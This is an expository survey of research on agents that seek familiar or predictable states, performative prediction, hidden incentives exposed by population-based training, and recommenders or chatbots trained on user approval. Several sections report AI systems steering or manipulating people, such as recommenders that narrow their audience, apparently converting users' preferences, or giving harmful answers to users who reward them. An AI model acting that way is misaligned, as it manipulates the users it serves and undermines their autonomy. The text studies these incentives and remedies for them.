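In *The Dark Room Problem*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2020, Sun and Firestone objected that Friston's answer could explain anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will, the same explanation works for giving to charity, and no behavior could count against the theory. They also argued that hunger provides no reason to leave, because hunger in a dark room grows predictably.

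Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, replied that an agent should minimize the free energy it expects over a long future. This expected free energy includes a term that rewards gaining information, so the agent leaves the room now to predict better later. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, appealed to optimistic predictions. An animal predicts that it will have healthy blood sugar and, when its blood sugar starts to fall, looks for food to make the prediction come true.

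In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone found both replies unsatisfactory. They wrote that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, but the theory was supposed to replace wants with predictions. People also make pessimistic predictions without trying to fulfill them. For example, someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch. Long-term learning is also hard to use as an explanation when a terminally ill patient takes an exciting trip, as some may, with little time left to benefit from better predictions.

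The charge of explaining anything has less force against an engineered agent, because its designers can write down its expectations before they see what it does. Schwartenbeck and colleagues give a formula for the value of a policy that shows what follows:

value = H(outcomes) + Σ P(outcome) × log P*(outcome)

P is the probability of an outcome under the policy, and P* is the probability that the agent's fixed preferences give it. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, and its preferences give each room 50%. Always choosing the same room has a value of 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, while visiting both equally often has a value of 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, so the agent explores. If its preferences instead give one room 99% and the other 1%, always choosing the preferred room has a value of −0.01 and splitting its visits equally has a value of −1.61, so the agent stays in the preferred room. The agent explores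 only among outcomes that its preferences already allow, so it leaves the dark room only if someone, or evolution, has made that room unattractive to it.

### Agents that also seek surprise

Engineers have tried a different solution, rewarding surprise as well. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy earns SMiRL's reward. The Explore policy earns the negative of what Control earns on its next turn, so it learns to leave the body where Control will have trouble restoring order.

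The test used a simulated building where some rooms were dark and empty and others had lights that changed color at random. The agent could see only a small area around itself. An agent trained with SMiRL alone stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall, while the paired Control and Explore policies eventually visited all the rooms. Control first learned to go to a dark room, and Explore learned to go back to the flashing lights. Control then learned to lock a door, which made it harder for Explore to return. An agent trained on familiarity can therefore learn to close off noisy places as well as move to quiet ones.

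In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained one part of a policy to maximize surprise and another to minimize it, without making the two compete. On a standard benchmark for learning without task rewards, the combination outperformed earlier methods that only maximized surprise.

Both of these methods fix how much each objective is used. Hugessen and colleagues instead let their agent choose one objective per episode. The agent mostly picks the objective that has scored higher so far and occasionally tries the other. The score is the percentage difference, in either direction, between the episode's entropy and that of an agent acting at random, so the agent learns to pursue whichever objective gives it more control over how much surprise it meets. It chose to maximize surprise in the maze and to minimize it in Tetris, and it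 did well in both over five seeds.

However, an agent can learn to control its surroundings and still do badly at the task. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the map densely with butterflies, an agent moving at random caught many by accident. The adaptive agent could make the biggest change by catching fewer, so it learned to avoid butterflies and scored poorly. In several simple Atari-style games, including Space Invaders, an agent trained on the real score had about the same entropy as a random one, so neither objective was a good guide to playing well.

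The results also vary between implementations. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did well because keeping entropy low meant not getting hit by cars. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer scored zero in the same game. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and small differences in how an agent models familiarity may affect whether crossing the road or waiting beside it looks more familiar.

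### Steadier prices and steadier people

In these games, the agent made blocks, fireballs and butterflies more predictable. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied SMiRL to a controller whose environment is people. The controller sets hourly electricity prices for office workers to move their consumption to hours when the building pays less for power. Its state includes how much electricity the workers used in each hour of the day, so a familiar state is a day on which they used electricity much as they had on previous days. Arnold and colleagues say that rewarding the controller for low surprise amounts to rewarding it for small changes in people's usage. They think this benefits the workers because a stable system is easier to adjust to.

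Arnold and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated workers. The controller's reward was the energy reward plus α times SMiRL's reward. With α at 0.12, the controller reached its final performance after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 for a controller without SMiRL. Both ended with the same energy reward, but the SMiRL controller produced steadier consumption throughout. With α at 0.01, SMiRL made no real difference. At 0.25 or above, the controller settled on worse prices than it did without SMiRL. Arnold and colleagues suggest that too much surprise minimization had hindered exploration.

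Each step stands for a day, so even the faster controller needed about 137 years of simulated office life. A controller for a real building would therefore have to learn mostly from a simulation, and the simulation would have to model people accurately. In this simulation, the controller led workers to bunch their consumption just before the expensive hours, which Arnold and colleagues acknowledge would be bad for the grid on a large scale. They blame the reward, which did not count that harm, rather than SMiRL. That seems right, but SMiRL did make consumption more consistent from day to day, and would do so whether the pattern was good or bad. SMiRL's reward also doesn't distinguish a disruption from a welcome change, so a worker who starts coming in at noon to look after a child in the mornings counts as a surprise.

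### How small errors add up

In SMiRL, familiarity usually means resemblance to earlier states in the current episode. Engineers more often try to keep an agent close to a fixed set of training data. Imitation learning gives the clearest example of why. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains a policy to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Recordings of a good driver rarely show the car at the edge of a ditch. If the policy drifts toward the ditch, it has few examples to follow, so it makes more errors and drifts further.

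Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 how costly this can be. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average rate at which the copy departs from the expert's choice in states that the expert visits. The copy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

ε × T²

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10. If errors did not compound and each reduced the score by one point, the expected loss would be ε × T, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles that loss to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40.

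In the worst case, a policy errs 10% of the time on its first step and never again in states the expert visits, so its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. If the first error puts it in a ditch from which it never recovers, it loses 1 point on each of the 100 steps, and its expected loss is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the same average error rate were spread evenly over the task, the expected loss would be about 5. A policy that can get back on the road loses far less, so the bound gives the largest possible loss but doesn't predict what a typical robot will do.

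In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In each round, the current policy drives, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. As in on-policy learning, the learner's own errors determine which states it trains on. If the expert can recover from a single error with little added cost, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. In the example above, it returns to 0.1 if recovery adds at most one point and the error rate stays at 0.001. That rate now has to hold in the states the learner visits, which may be harder.

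DAgger makes more states familiar, so the agent has less need to avoid them, but it requires an expert's time. Some newer methods use that time mainly to teach the agent how to return to familiar states. *InfraVLA* (2026) lets a navigation policy leave a demonstrated path, after which a supervisor takes over and drives it back. Only the return trip goes into the training data. The supervisor is a route-planning program in simulation and would be a person on a real robot. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses no new supervision. It slightly alters the robot's recorded position and keeps only the later part of the demonstrated movement as a target. The policy can choose any earlier movement that leads from the altered position back to the demonstration.

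### Treating the unknown as a trap

Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem, but the learner has no expert to ask. It receives a fixed log of states, actions and rewards and cannot try actions during training. If it values each state by the best action available there, as Q-learning does, it will tend to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, often ones the log hardly covers. An agent learning from live experience would try such an action, get less reward than it expected and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot. Designers therefore make it pessimistic about whatever the log does not cover.

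MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this inside a learned simulation. It trains several models on the log to predict what each action leads to. Where their predictions disagree by more than a set amount, MOReL treats the action as unknown and makes it lead to a halt state with a large penalty and no exit. The learner then looks for the best policy in this simulation, and that policy will mostly stay where the log is informative.

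Suppose the can-collecting robot's log contains thousands of trips down a corridor, which yielded 5 cans on average, and none through the lounge. The learned models predict an average of 8 cans for a trip through the lounge, but their individual predictions range from 1 to 15. A learner that relied only on the average would send the robot through the lounge. MOReL gives that trip a penalty of, say, 100 and sends the robot down the corridor. This prevents a fall if the lounge has stairs, but if the lounge has 8 cans, the robot collects 3 fewer cans on every trip. The mistake would go undetected because the robot would never log a trip through the lounge.

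### Robots that find their way back

MOReL keeps a policy away from unknown states during planning. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) instead lets a robot stray and then returns it to familiar states. It starts with a policy that copies demonstrations and trains a second network to predict what the robot's cameras will show after a given series of movements. This network learns from the demonstrations and from the policy's own attempts, including failed ones, which provide examples of straying.

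While the robot works, the system compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the nearest image in the demonstrations. The policy acts as usual unless that distance exceeds a threshold, in which case the system adjusts the planned movements to bring the predicted image closer to a demonstrated one. Familiarity is an explicit objective here, but only when the robot has strayed from the demonstrations.

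Sun and Song tested this on five sets of simulated manipulation tasks, keeping only a fifth of the available demonstrations for four of them. The table gives average success rates over three saved versions of each policy, tested from 50 new starting conditions. In the middle column, the policy also trained on its own successful attempts.

| Task | Demonstrations only | With own successes added | With return to demonstrated states |
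|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The middle column is the more telling comparison because that policy also benefited from extra practice. Returning to demonstrated states did better on four of the five tasks and tied on Square. The advantage was never more than 10 points, and the robot still failed at Tool Hang most of the time, so returning to a familiar state was often not enough to finish the task. CQL, a form of Q-learning that is pessimistic about actions outside its data, never succeeded on four of the five tasks and succeeded 29% of the time on Push-T. At least in these experiments, pessimism alone worked poorly compared with copying the demonstrations.

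Robots without such help still recover unreliably. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests policies from points where something has already gone wrong. When the scene had changed during the robot's approach to an object, three leading policies recovered in 12%, 24% and 50% of trials. After a wrong pose during the approach, the rates were 42%, 42% and 60%.

The nearest familiar state may also be a bad place to go. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) uses Sun and Song's method for robots that share a workspace with people. Such a robot may leave its demonstrated path to avoid someone, not because it made an error, and returning too early could bring it back toward the person. The system therefore has a separate controller for avoidance and trains its predictions on the states that real avoidance movements produce.

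Simpler systems follow a fixed sequence of remedies. In *InFeR* (2025), a navigating robot backs up through known safe states or turns away from whatever looks unfamiliar, and asks a person for help if several attempts fail. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) pauses the robot, then nudges it, and finally restarts the task from a position similar to those it has succeeded from before. Restarting this way steers the robot toward favorable states, whereas Sun and Song's method steers it toward familiar ones. The difference matters when the demonstrations include positions that were easy for the expert but are hard for the robot.

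### When familiarity is worth the price

Keeping an agent near familiar states makes most sense when the demonstrations already show a good way to do the job and unfamiliar states could be dangerous. A robot arm that has drifted away from its demonstrations usually gains nothing by exploring. Berseth and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a penalty for unusual behavior might restrain an agent whose designers specified its reward badly, since the behavior they failed to foresee would probably be unusual.

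The case for rewarding familiarity is weaker when the best solution lies outside the data or when other people share the surroundings the agent keeps steady. A robot that backs up changes only its own position, but a robot that locks a door, or a controller that holds office workers to last month's habits, makes its surroundings more familiar by limiting what other people can do.

Rewarding familiarity also means that designers learn less about unfamiliar states. Suppose the robot in the two-room office fails on 1% of its steps in the kitchen and 20% in the lounge. When it spends 83% of its time in the kitchen, it fails on 4.2% of its steps overall. A reward for familiarity that raises this share to 96% cuts the failure rate to 1.7%, which benefits anyone who works there. But the robot now takes only 38 of every 1,000 steps in the lounge, down from 167, so its designers need more than four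 times as long to collect the same number of examples from the room where it needs them most. If someone closes the kitchen for repairs, the robot will fail on 20% of its steps, as it would have without the reward.

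## When does a prediction system make its inputs easier to predict?

SMiRL deliberately trains agents to make their world more predictable. People who build a system to forecast clicks or hospital admissions usually want it to predict the world as it is, but a system scored on accuracy can also improve its score by making the world simpler. Whether training produces this behavior depends less on the score than on what training compares. If training only corrects each prediction against its own outcome, it doesn't favor predictions that simplify later inputs. It can favor predictors that simplify their inputs if some step compares whole predictors in environments that their own earlier outputs have shaped.

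Krueger and colleagues, who distinguished between incentives that are hidden from a learner and those revealed to it, tested this with two very simple tasks they call unit tests. In each, a learner can do worse now in order to do better later, and it passes if it doesn't make that trade.

### A worse prediction that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² when a hidden switch is on and is exactly zero when the switch is off. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the switch is off on the next step; otherwise it is on.

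Predictions are scored by squared error. Predicting c for a number with mean zero and variance v gives an average loss of v + c², so the best prediction for the present step is always zero for both numbers. A learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of σ² + 1 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number, but the first number then never varies, so its total loss is about 1.25. A far-sighted learner therefore does better by predicting just over 0.5 whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, doing so reduces the loss from 2 to about 1.25.

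Ordinary training can't teach a system to accept a larger error on the second number in exchange for a smaller error on the other number one step later. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For the second number, that direction is always toward zero on average, however large σ² is. The later reduction in error has no effect on how training adjusts the prediction that caused it. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way passed their test for this behavior.

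### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The other test uses reinforcement learning. On each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by half a point and lowers its next reward by one point, whatever the agent did before. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time and average −0.5 per step, although steady cooperation would earn 0. Cooperating is the better choice only if the agent gives the next reward more than half the weight of the current one.

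Defecting is the correct choice in this test because cooperating represents behavior that designers of a myopic system want to avoid, such as a recommender accepting a few bad predictions today to get an audience that is easier to predict tomorrow.

The agent's policy is a single number, its probability p of cooperating. If q is the probability that the previous move was cooperative, the average reward is

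q − 0.5 × p − 0.5

Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and set the discount factor to zero so that only the immediate reward counted. This setup in effect treats q as fixed, so training lowers p. But if the agent keeps the same policy for a while, q equals p and the average reward is 0.5 × p − 0.5, which rises with p. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Any procedure that compares agents by their rewards in situations they created will tend to select the cooperator.

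### How selection among learners reveals the incentive

Population-based training is such a procedure, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. The copies include the learned parameters as well as the settings, so the procedure can directly select for a policy. In both unit tests, Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners only by their results on the last step of the interval.

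Learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive without this outer layer of selection, but they often did with it, even though each learner's own training was just as myopic and the score was the same. Failures were more common when the intervals were short, so that selection happened more often, and when the population was large, because it was then more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

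Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. One is a longer horizon. If an interval lasts ten steps, the reward on the tenth depends on the learner's move on the ninth, so selection can favor giving up reward now for more later, even though the learner's own updates reflect only the immediate loss. To isolate this effect, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

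Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with intervals of one step. The proposed explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with the state it is in. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to earn more. In the paper's example, five learners always cooperate, and selection happens after every step. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 while the rest earn 0, and selection replaces one of them with a copy of the defector. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step, while the copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated. On the step after that, both defectors earn −0.5, less than the three remaining cooperators, and selection starts to remove them.

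Correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer layer. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, which reduces its table to two entries, the average immediate rewards for defecting and for cooperating. The agent moved at random on 10% of its steps. If each move were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its previous move, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. When defecting has the higher average, the agent defects several times in a row, which lowers that average again.

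In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, with both entries close to −0.07. A larger set that included those five had 10 failures in 30 runs, and the behavior persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. They had given the agent an artificial memory of having earned −0.5 by defecting, and set its imaginary previous move to cooperation. Without these starting conditions, it always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it gives no reason to think such failures are common in ordinary Q-learning.

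It is also a result about learning algorithms, and the test is harder to apply to a finished model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a post by one of the experimenters, considers language models, which learn to predict text that their own outputs did not influence. If the game is described in a prompt, the model's answer might depend on the wording. The post suggests instead fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning and seeing whether it cooperates anyway. Even then, the model might be imitating far-sighted people in its training text, or might recognize a published test.

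### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive in that copy gains the full point. In the formula for average reward, q now depends on another learner's policy, so a learner can improve its rank only by lowering its own p.

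In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners without selection. In the Q-learning experiment, no agent cooperated most of the time, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% in a population of 10 with selection after every step.

The same logic applies when a company compares two recommenders. If each has its own group of users for a year and the company keeps the more accurate one, a recommender can improve its chances by making its users easier to predict. If the company instead reassigns users at random on every visit, both recommenders serve users whom both have influenced, so neither gains an advantage over the other from its own influence.

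### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to see what these mechanisms might do in a less artificial setting. The site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article based on their interests. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the click.

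The user's type then becomes more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much it likes the top article. Its interest in that kind of article also rises slightly, even without a click. This second rule is based on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable after seeing it before. Both changes can make prediction easier. A recommender with one type of user left has to learn one set of interests instead of ten, and users with a single strong interest click more predictably than users with many weak ones.

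The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, and population-based training selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. The audience was typically reduced to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

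Some of this drift isn't evidence about incentives, because the designers built it into the simulation. Showing an article always increases interest in it, and users who like what they see always return more often. The experiment therefore can't show that real readers change in this way, or how fast. But it can compare two training methods under the same conditions. The selection step was the only planned difference between them, so it must have caused the additional drift.

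The cause of the faster drift is less certain. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, and in this simulation that strengthens their loyalty. Faster drift could therefore be a side effect of faster learning. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by comparing drift at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection caused more drift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. But drift also raises accuracy, so equally accurate recommenders may not be equally skilled. Selecting recommenders for their accuracy on a fixed sample of the original users could separate skill from the effect of drift. This would still reward better prediction, but a recommender would no longer rank higher for making its audience easier to predict.

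The pattern held for other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. However, context swapping did not significantly reduce the drift caused by selection, and mainly hindered learning in the trials without selection. Copies of a unit test always follow the same rules, so a learner can move between them without relearning anything, but the simulated audiences began alike and became different, so a prediction that suited one could be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for this environment.

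### Stable and optimal predictors

The unit tests are special cases of a more general problem that economists studied long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

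Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the problem to systems that learn from data. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Write D(θ) for the data that people generate once predictor θ is in use, and Risk(θ, D) for its average error on data D. They define two kinds of solution:

- A predictor θ is stable if no other predictor has a lower risk on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
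- A predictor θ is optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) is as low as possible, counting each alternative on the data that it would produce.

One example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a website that predicts whether visitors will click on a particular video. Suppose the site displays videos more prominently when it predicts a higher click rate for them. If it predicted 50% for this video, 70% of visitors would click, and each point added to the prediction would raise the click rate by 0.2 points.

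If the site predicts 70%, 74% of visitors click. Engineers retrain the system on the new data and it predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, both numbers settle at 75%. This predictor is stable because its prediction exactly matches the click rate it helps produce. Its average squared error is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875.

The optimal prediction is 83.3%. The click rate is then only 76.7%, so the prediction is 6.7 percentage points too high, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The overestimate makes clicks more certain, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate itself adds. A learner in the supervised unit test makes the same tradeoff when it predicts 0.5 instead of 0.

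Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate these effects into learning (predicting current data better) and steering (moving the data to where errors are smaller). Switching from the stable predictor to the optimal one raises the site's error on its current visitors by 0.0069, but the resulting change in visitors lowers the error by 0.0111. This resembles the earlier split of a robot's gain into acting better in each room and spending more time in the better room.

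Even the stable predictor makes visitors easier to predict than they were at 70%. This steering is a side effect of feedback, and nothing in retraining favored it. Retraining would not keep a system at the optimal prediction of 83.3%, because it treats the latest data as fixed and would immediately correct the prediction back toward the observed 76.7%. A system reaches 83.3% and stays there only if its training accounts for how visitors respond, either by modeling their response or by comparing predictors after each has changed its own audience. Population-based training does the latter.

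When predicting an outcome makes it less likely, reducing error can conflict with the system's purpose. Suppose a school district predicts which students will drop out and gives more help to those at higher predicted risk. In one group, 70% would drop out if the prediction were 50%, and each additional point of predicted risk brings help that lowers the rate by 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 66.7%, which matches the dropout rate it produces. The optimal prediction, which minimizes error, is 64.3%, and 67.1% drop out, about five more students per thousand. It understates the risk because more help would bring the dropout rate closer to 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

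A stable solution can be far from optimal. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* adapts an example in which a shop sets prices as though demand were fixed. Suppose a product priced at $10 sells 8 units a day, and each extra dollar loses 2 sales. As long as anyone is buying, the shop predicts that a higher price would earn more. The only stable price is $14, at which nobody buys and the shop expects every price to earn nothing. The optimal price is $7, which brings in $98 a day. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) make the same point more generally in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, and give conditions under which a designer can search for the optimum directly.

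Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable predictor if the loss is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictor. In the video example, each round closes 80% of the remaining gap. But suppose an app predicts the chance that a road will be clear, and each percentage point added to the prediction sends so many drivers there that the actual chance falls by 1.2 points. Each retraining then overshoots by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal predictors lie close together under slightly different conditions, including a limit on how fast the loss can change. Under those conditions, a system has less to gain by steering beyond what retraining already produces.

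Accurate prediction may be possible even without such conditions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a system can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how its predictions influence them. This result covers only accuracy, and accurate predictions can still produce outcomes nobody wanted.

### What is known about deployed systems

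Most of this work is mathematical. To tell whether a real system is at a stable point or has steered past it, researchers would need to know what data each alternative predictor would have produced. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no study that has recorded such data from real deployments. Collecting it would mean deploying many predictors and waiting for people to respond to each, which could be unethical and, for a bank's loan applicants, might take years. Experiments instead usually use invented data or add an assumed response to a real dataset. Like the news simulation, they can compare training methods but can't show how strongly people react.

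There is better evidence that the outputs of real systems influence what people do. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers and collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also contained advertisements or shopping boxes, the combined reduction was 66%. People's clicks therefore depended partly on the order of the results, not only on fixed preferences.

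A search engine that learns from clicks therefore receives data that its own rankings helped to produce. This suggests that it has an opportunity to steer that data. But the researchers chose the rearrangements, and they measured clicks on the same page, not lasting changes in what people search for. The experiment doesn't show that Google's training led its search engine to find or exploit this opportunity.

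Public services often lack the records to show even whether predictions changed outcomes. Wisconsin's education department gave schools dropout-risk scores from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department issued no rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. If a student with a high risk score graduated, nobody can tell from the data whether the score was wrong or prompted help that worked.

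Scotland has a similar problem with a score that estimates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a new version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the old version's scores. If a high score led a doctor to prevent an admission, the new model would be trained to rate similar patients as low risk. Liley and colleagues also trained a model on data up to 2014 and, without updating it, found no significant loss of accuracy through 2017. This is reassuring for routine use, but the old score was available throughout, so we can't tell from the steady accuracy how much that score changed admissions.

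Some newer work tries to measure the effect by studying the people who respond to predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) derives limits on a model's error from the sample size and the share of people in the sample whose behavior changed because of a prediction. It illustrates these limits with records from Germany's employment service, where a prediction of long unemployment can get a person into a training program. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting the influence of predictions during data collection, before a model is deployed, and notes that few others have studied this.

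Accuracy after deployment is a poor substitute for such tests, and the clearest examples come from medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyzes models that harm patients yet stay accurate. For example, a model may predict that a patient will die soon, which leads doctors to replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient then dies. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes the reverse problem, in which a warning looks like a false alarm because it led to successful treatment.

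Suppose two tools each warn that 100 patients will die, 60 of whom would die under their usual care. Doctors respond to the first tool's warnings with better treatment that saves 30 of the 60, so 30 warnings come true. They respond to the second tool's warnings by giving up too early, and 80 patients die, so 80 warnings come true. A hospital that tried both and kept the one whose warnings came true more often would keep the second, which led to 20 extra deaths. It could avoid this by withholding the warnings for a random group of patients and comparing death rates. But once doctors rely on a tool, withholding its warnings may put patients at risk.

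## Does training on user feedback teach models to change users?

Companies that run chatbots and news feeds often train them on approval, counting a click, a rating or a thumbs-up as reward. A system trained this way can get more reward by serving its users better, but also by changing them into people it already serves well. Simulated recommenders have learned to change users in this way when their training rewarded long-run engagement. Language models trained on simulated feedback have mostly learned instead to recognize the users who reward harmful answers and to give those users harmful answers.

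### When a user's tastes can change

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a situation consists of the state s of the outside world and the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges events. An action can change both, so the rules of the environment give the probability

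T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

of moving to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so one event can be worth different amounts depending on which version of the person judges it.

Suppose a news app has plenty of good sports stories but few good science stories. It earns an average of 0.9 points per story from a sports fan and 0.6 from a science fan. If it shows a science fan a sports story, it earns nothing for that story, but the reader becomes a sports fan from then on. Over n stories, the app earns

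- 0.6 × n if it leaves the science fan alone
- 0.9 × (n − 1) if it converts the science fan at the start

Over three stories, converting a science fan and not converting one both earn 1.8 points. Over four stories, converting earns 2.7 points and not converting earns 2.4. Over thirty, the totals are 26.1 and 18. A myopic learner compares only the points from the first story, 0 for converting and 0.6 for not converting, so it never converts anyone. If the app could earn 0.8 points per story from science fans, the two totals would not be equal until nine stories.

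Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person's reward function can change once and not change back. If the changed person would yield a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes readers trust the site less later. A myopic recommender will use it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that it isn't worthwhile. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

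We also can't tell from the numbers whether a conversion is wrong. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points, but then he becomes a believer and it gains 100 for each further one it shows him. The same numbers could describe a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves the rest. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because he wants no conspiracy theories before he becomes a believer but wants more of them afterward.

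### Eight definitions of serving someone well

If a person's judgments can change, a designer has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies each answer to the science fan, assuming this reader would have stayed one without the app.

| Objective | What it maximizes | Does it convert the science fan? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as judged by the person at that moment | Yes, from four stories | Rewards influence that pays off over time |
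| Final reward | Every step as judged by the person at the end | Yes, even with one story | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Every step as judged by the person at the start | No | Holds people to views they might outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step as judged by the person they would have become without the system | No | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still cause unwanted influence |
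| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided the person changes just as they would have without the system | No | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | No | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step as judged by one chosen version of the person | Only if the designers choose the sports fan | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
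| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of the person finds at least as good as having no system | Only if the science fan would also rate the result that highly | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that maximizes final reward turns the reader into a sports fan even when it has only one story to show, because the new fan looks back on that story and gives it 0.9, whereas a science story would have earned 0.6. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closer to maximizing real-time reward.

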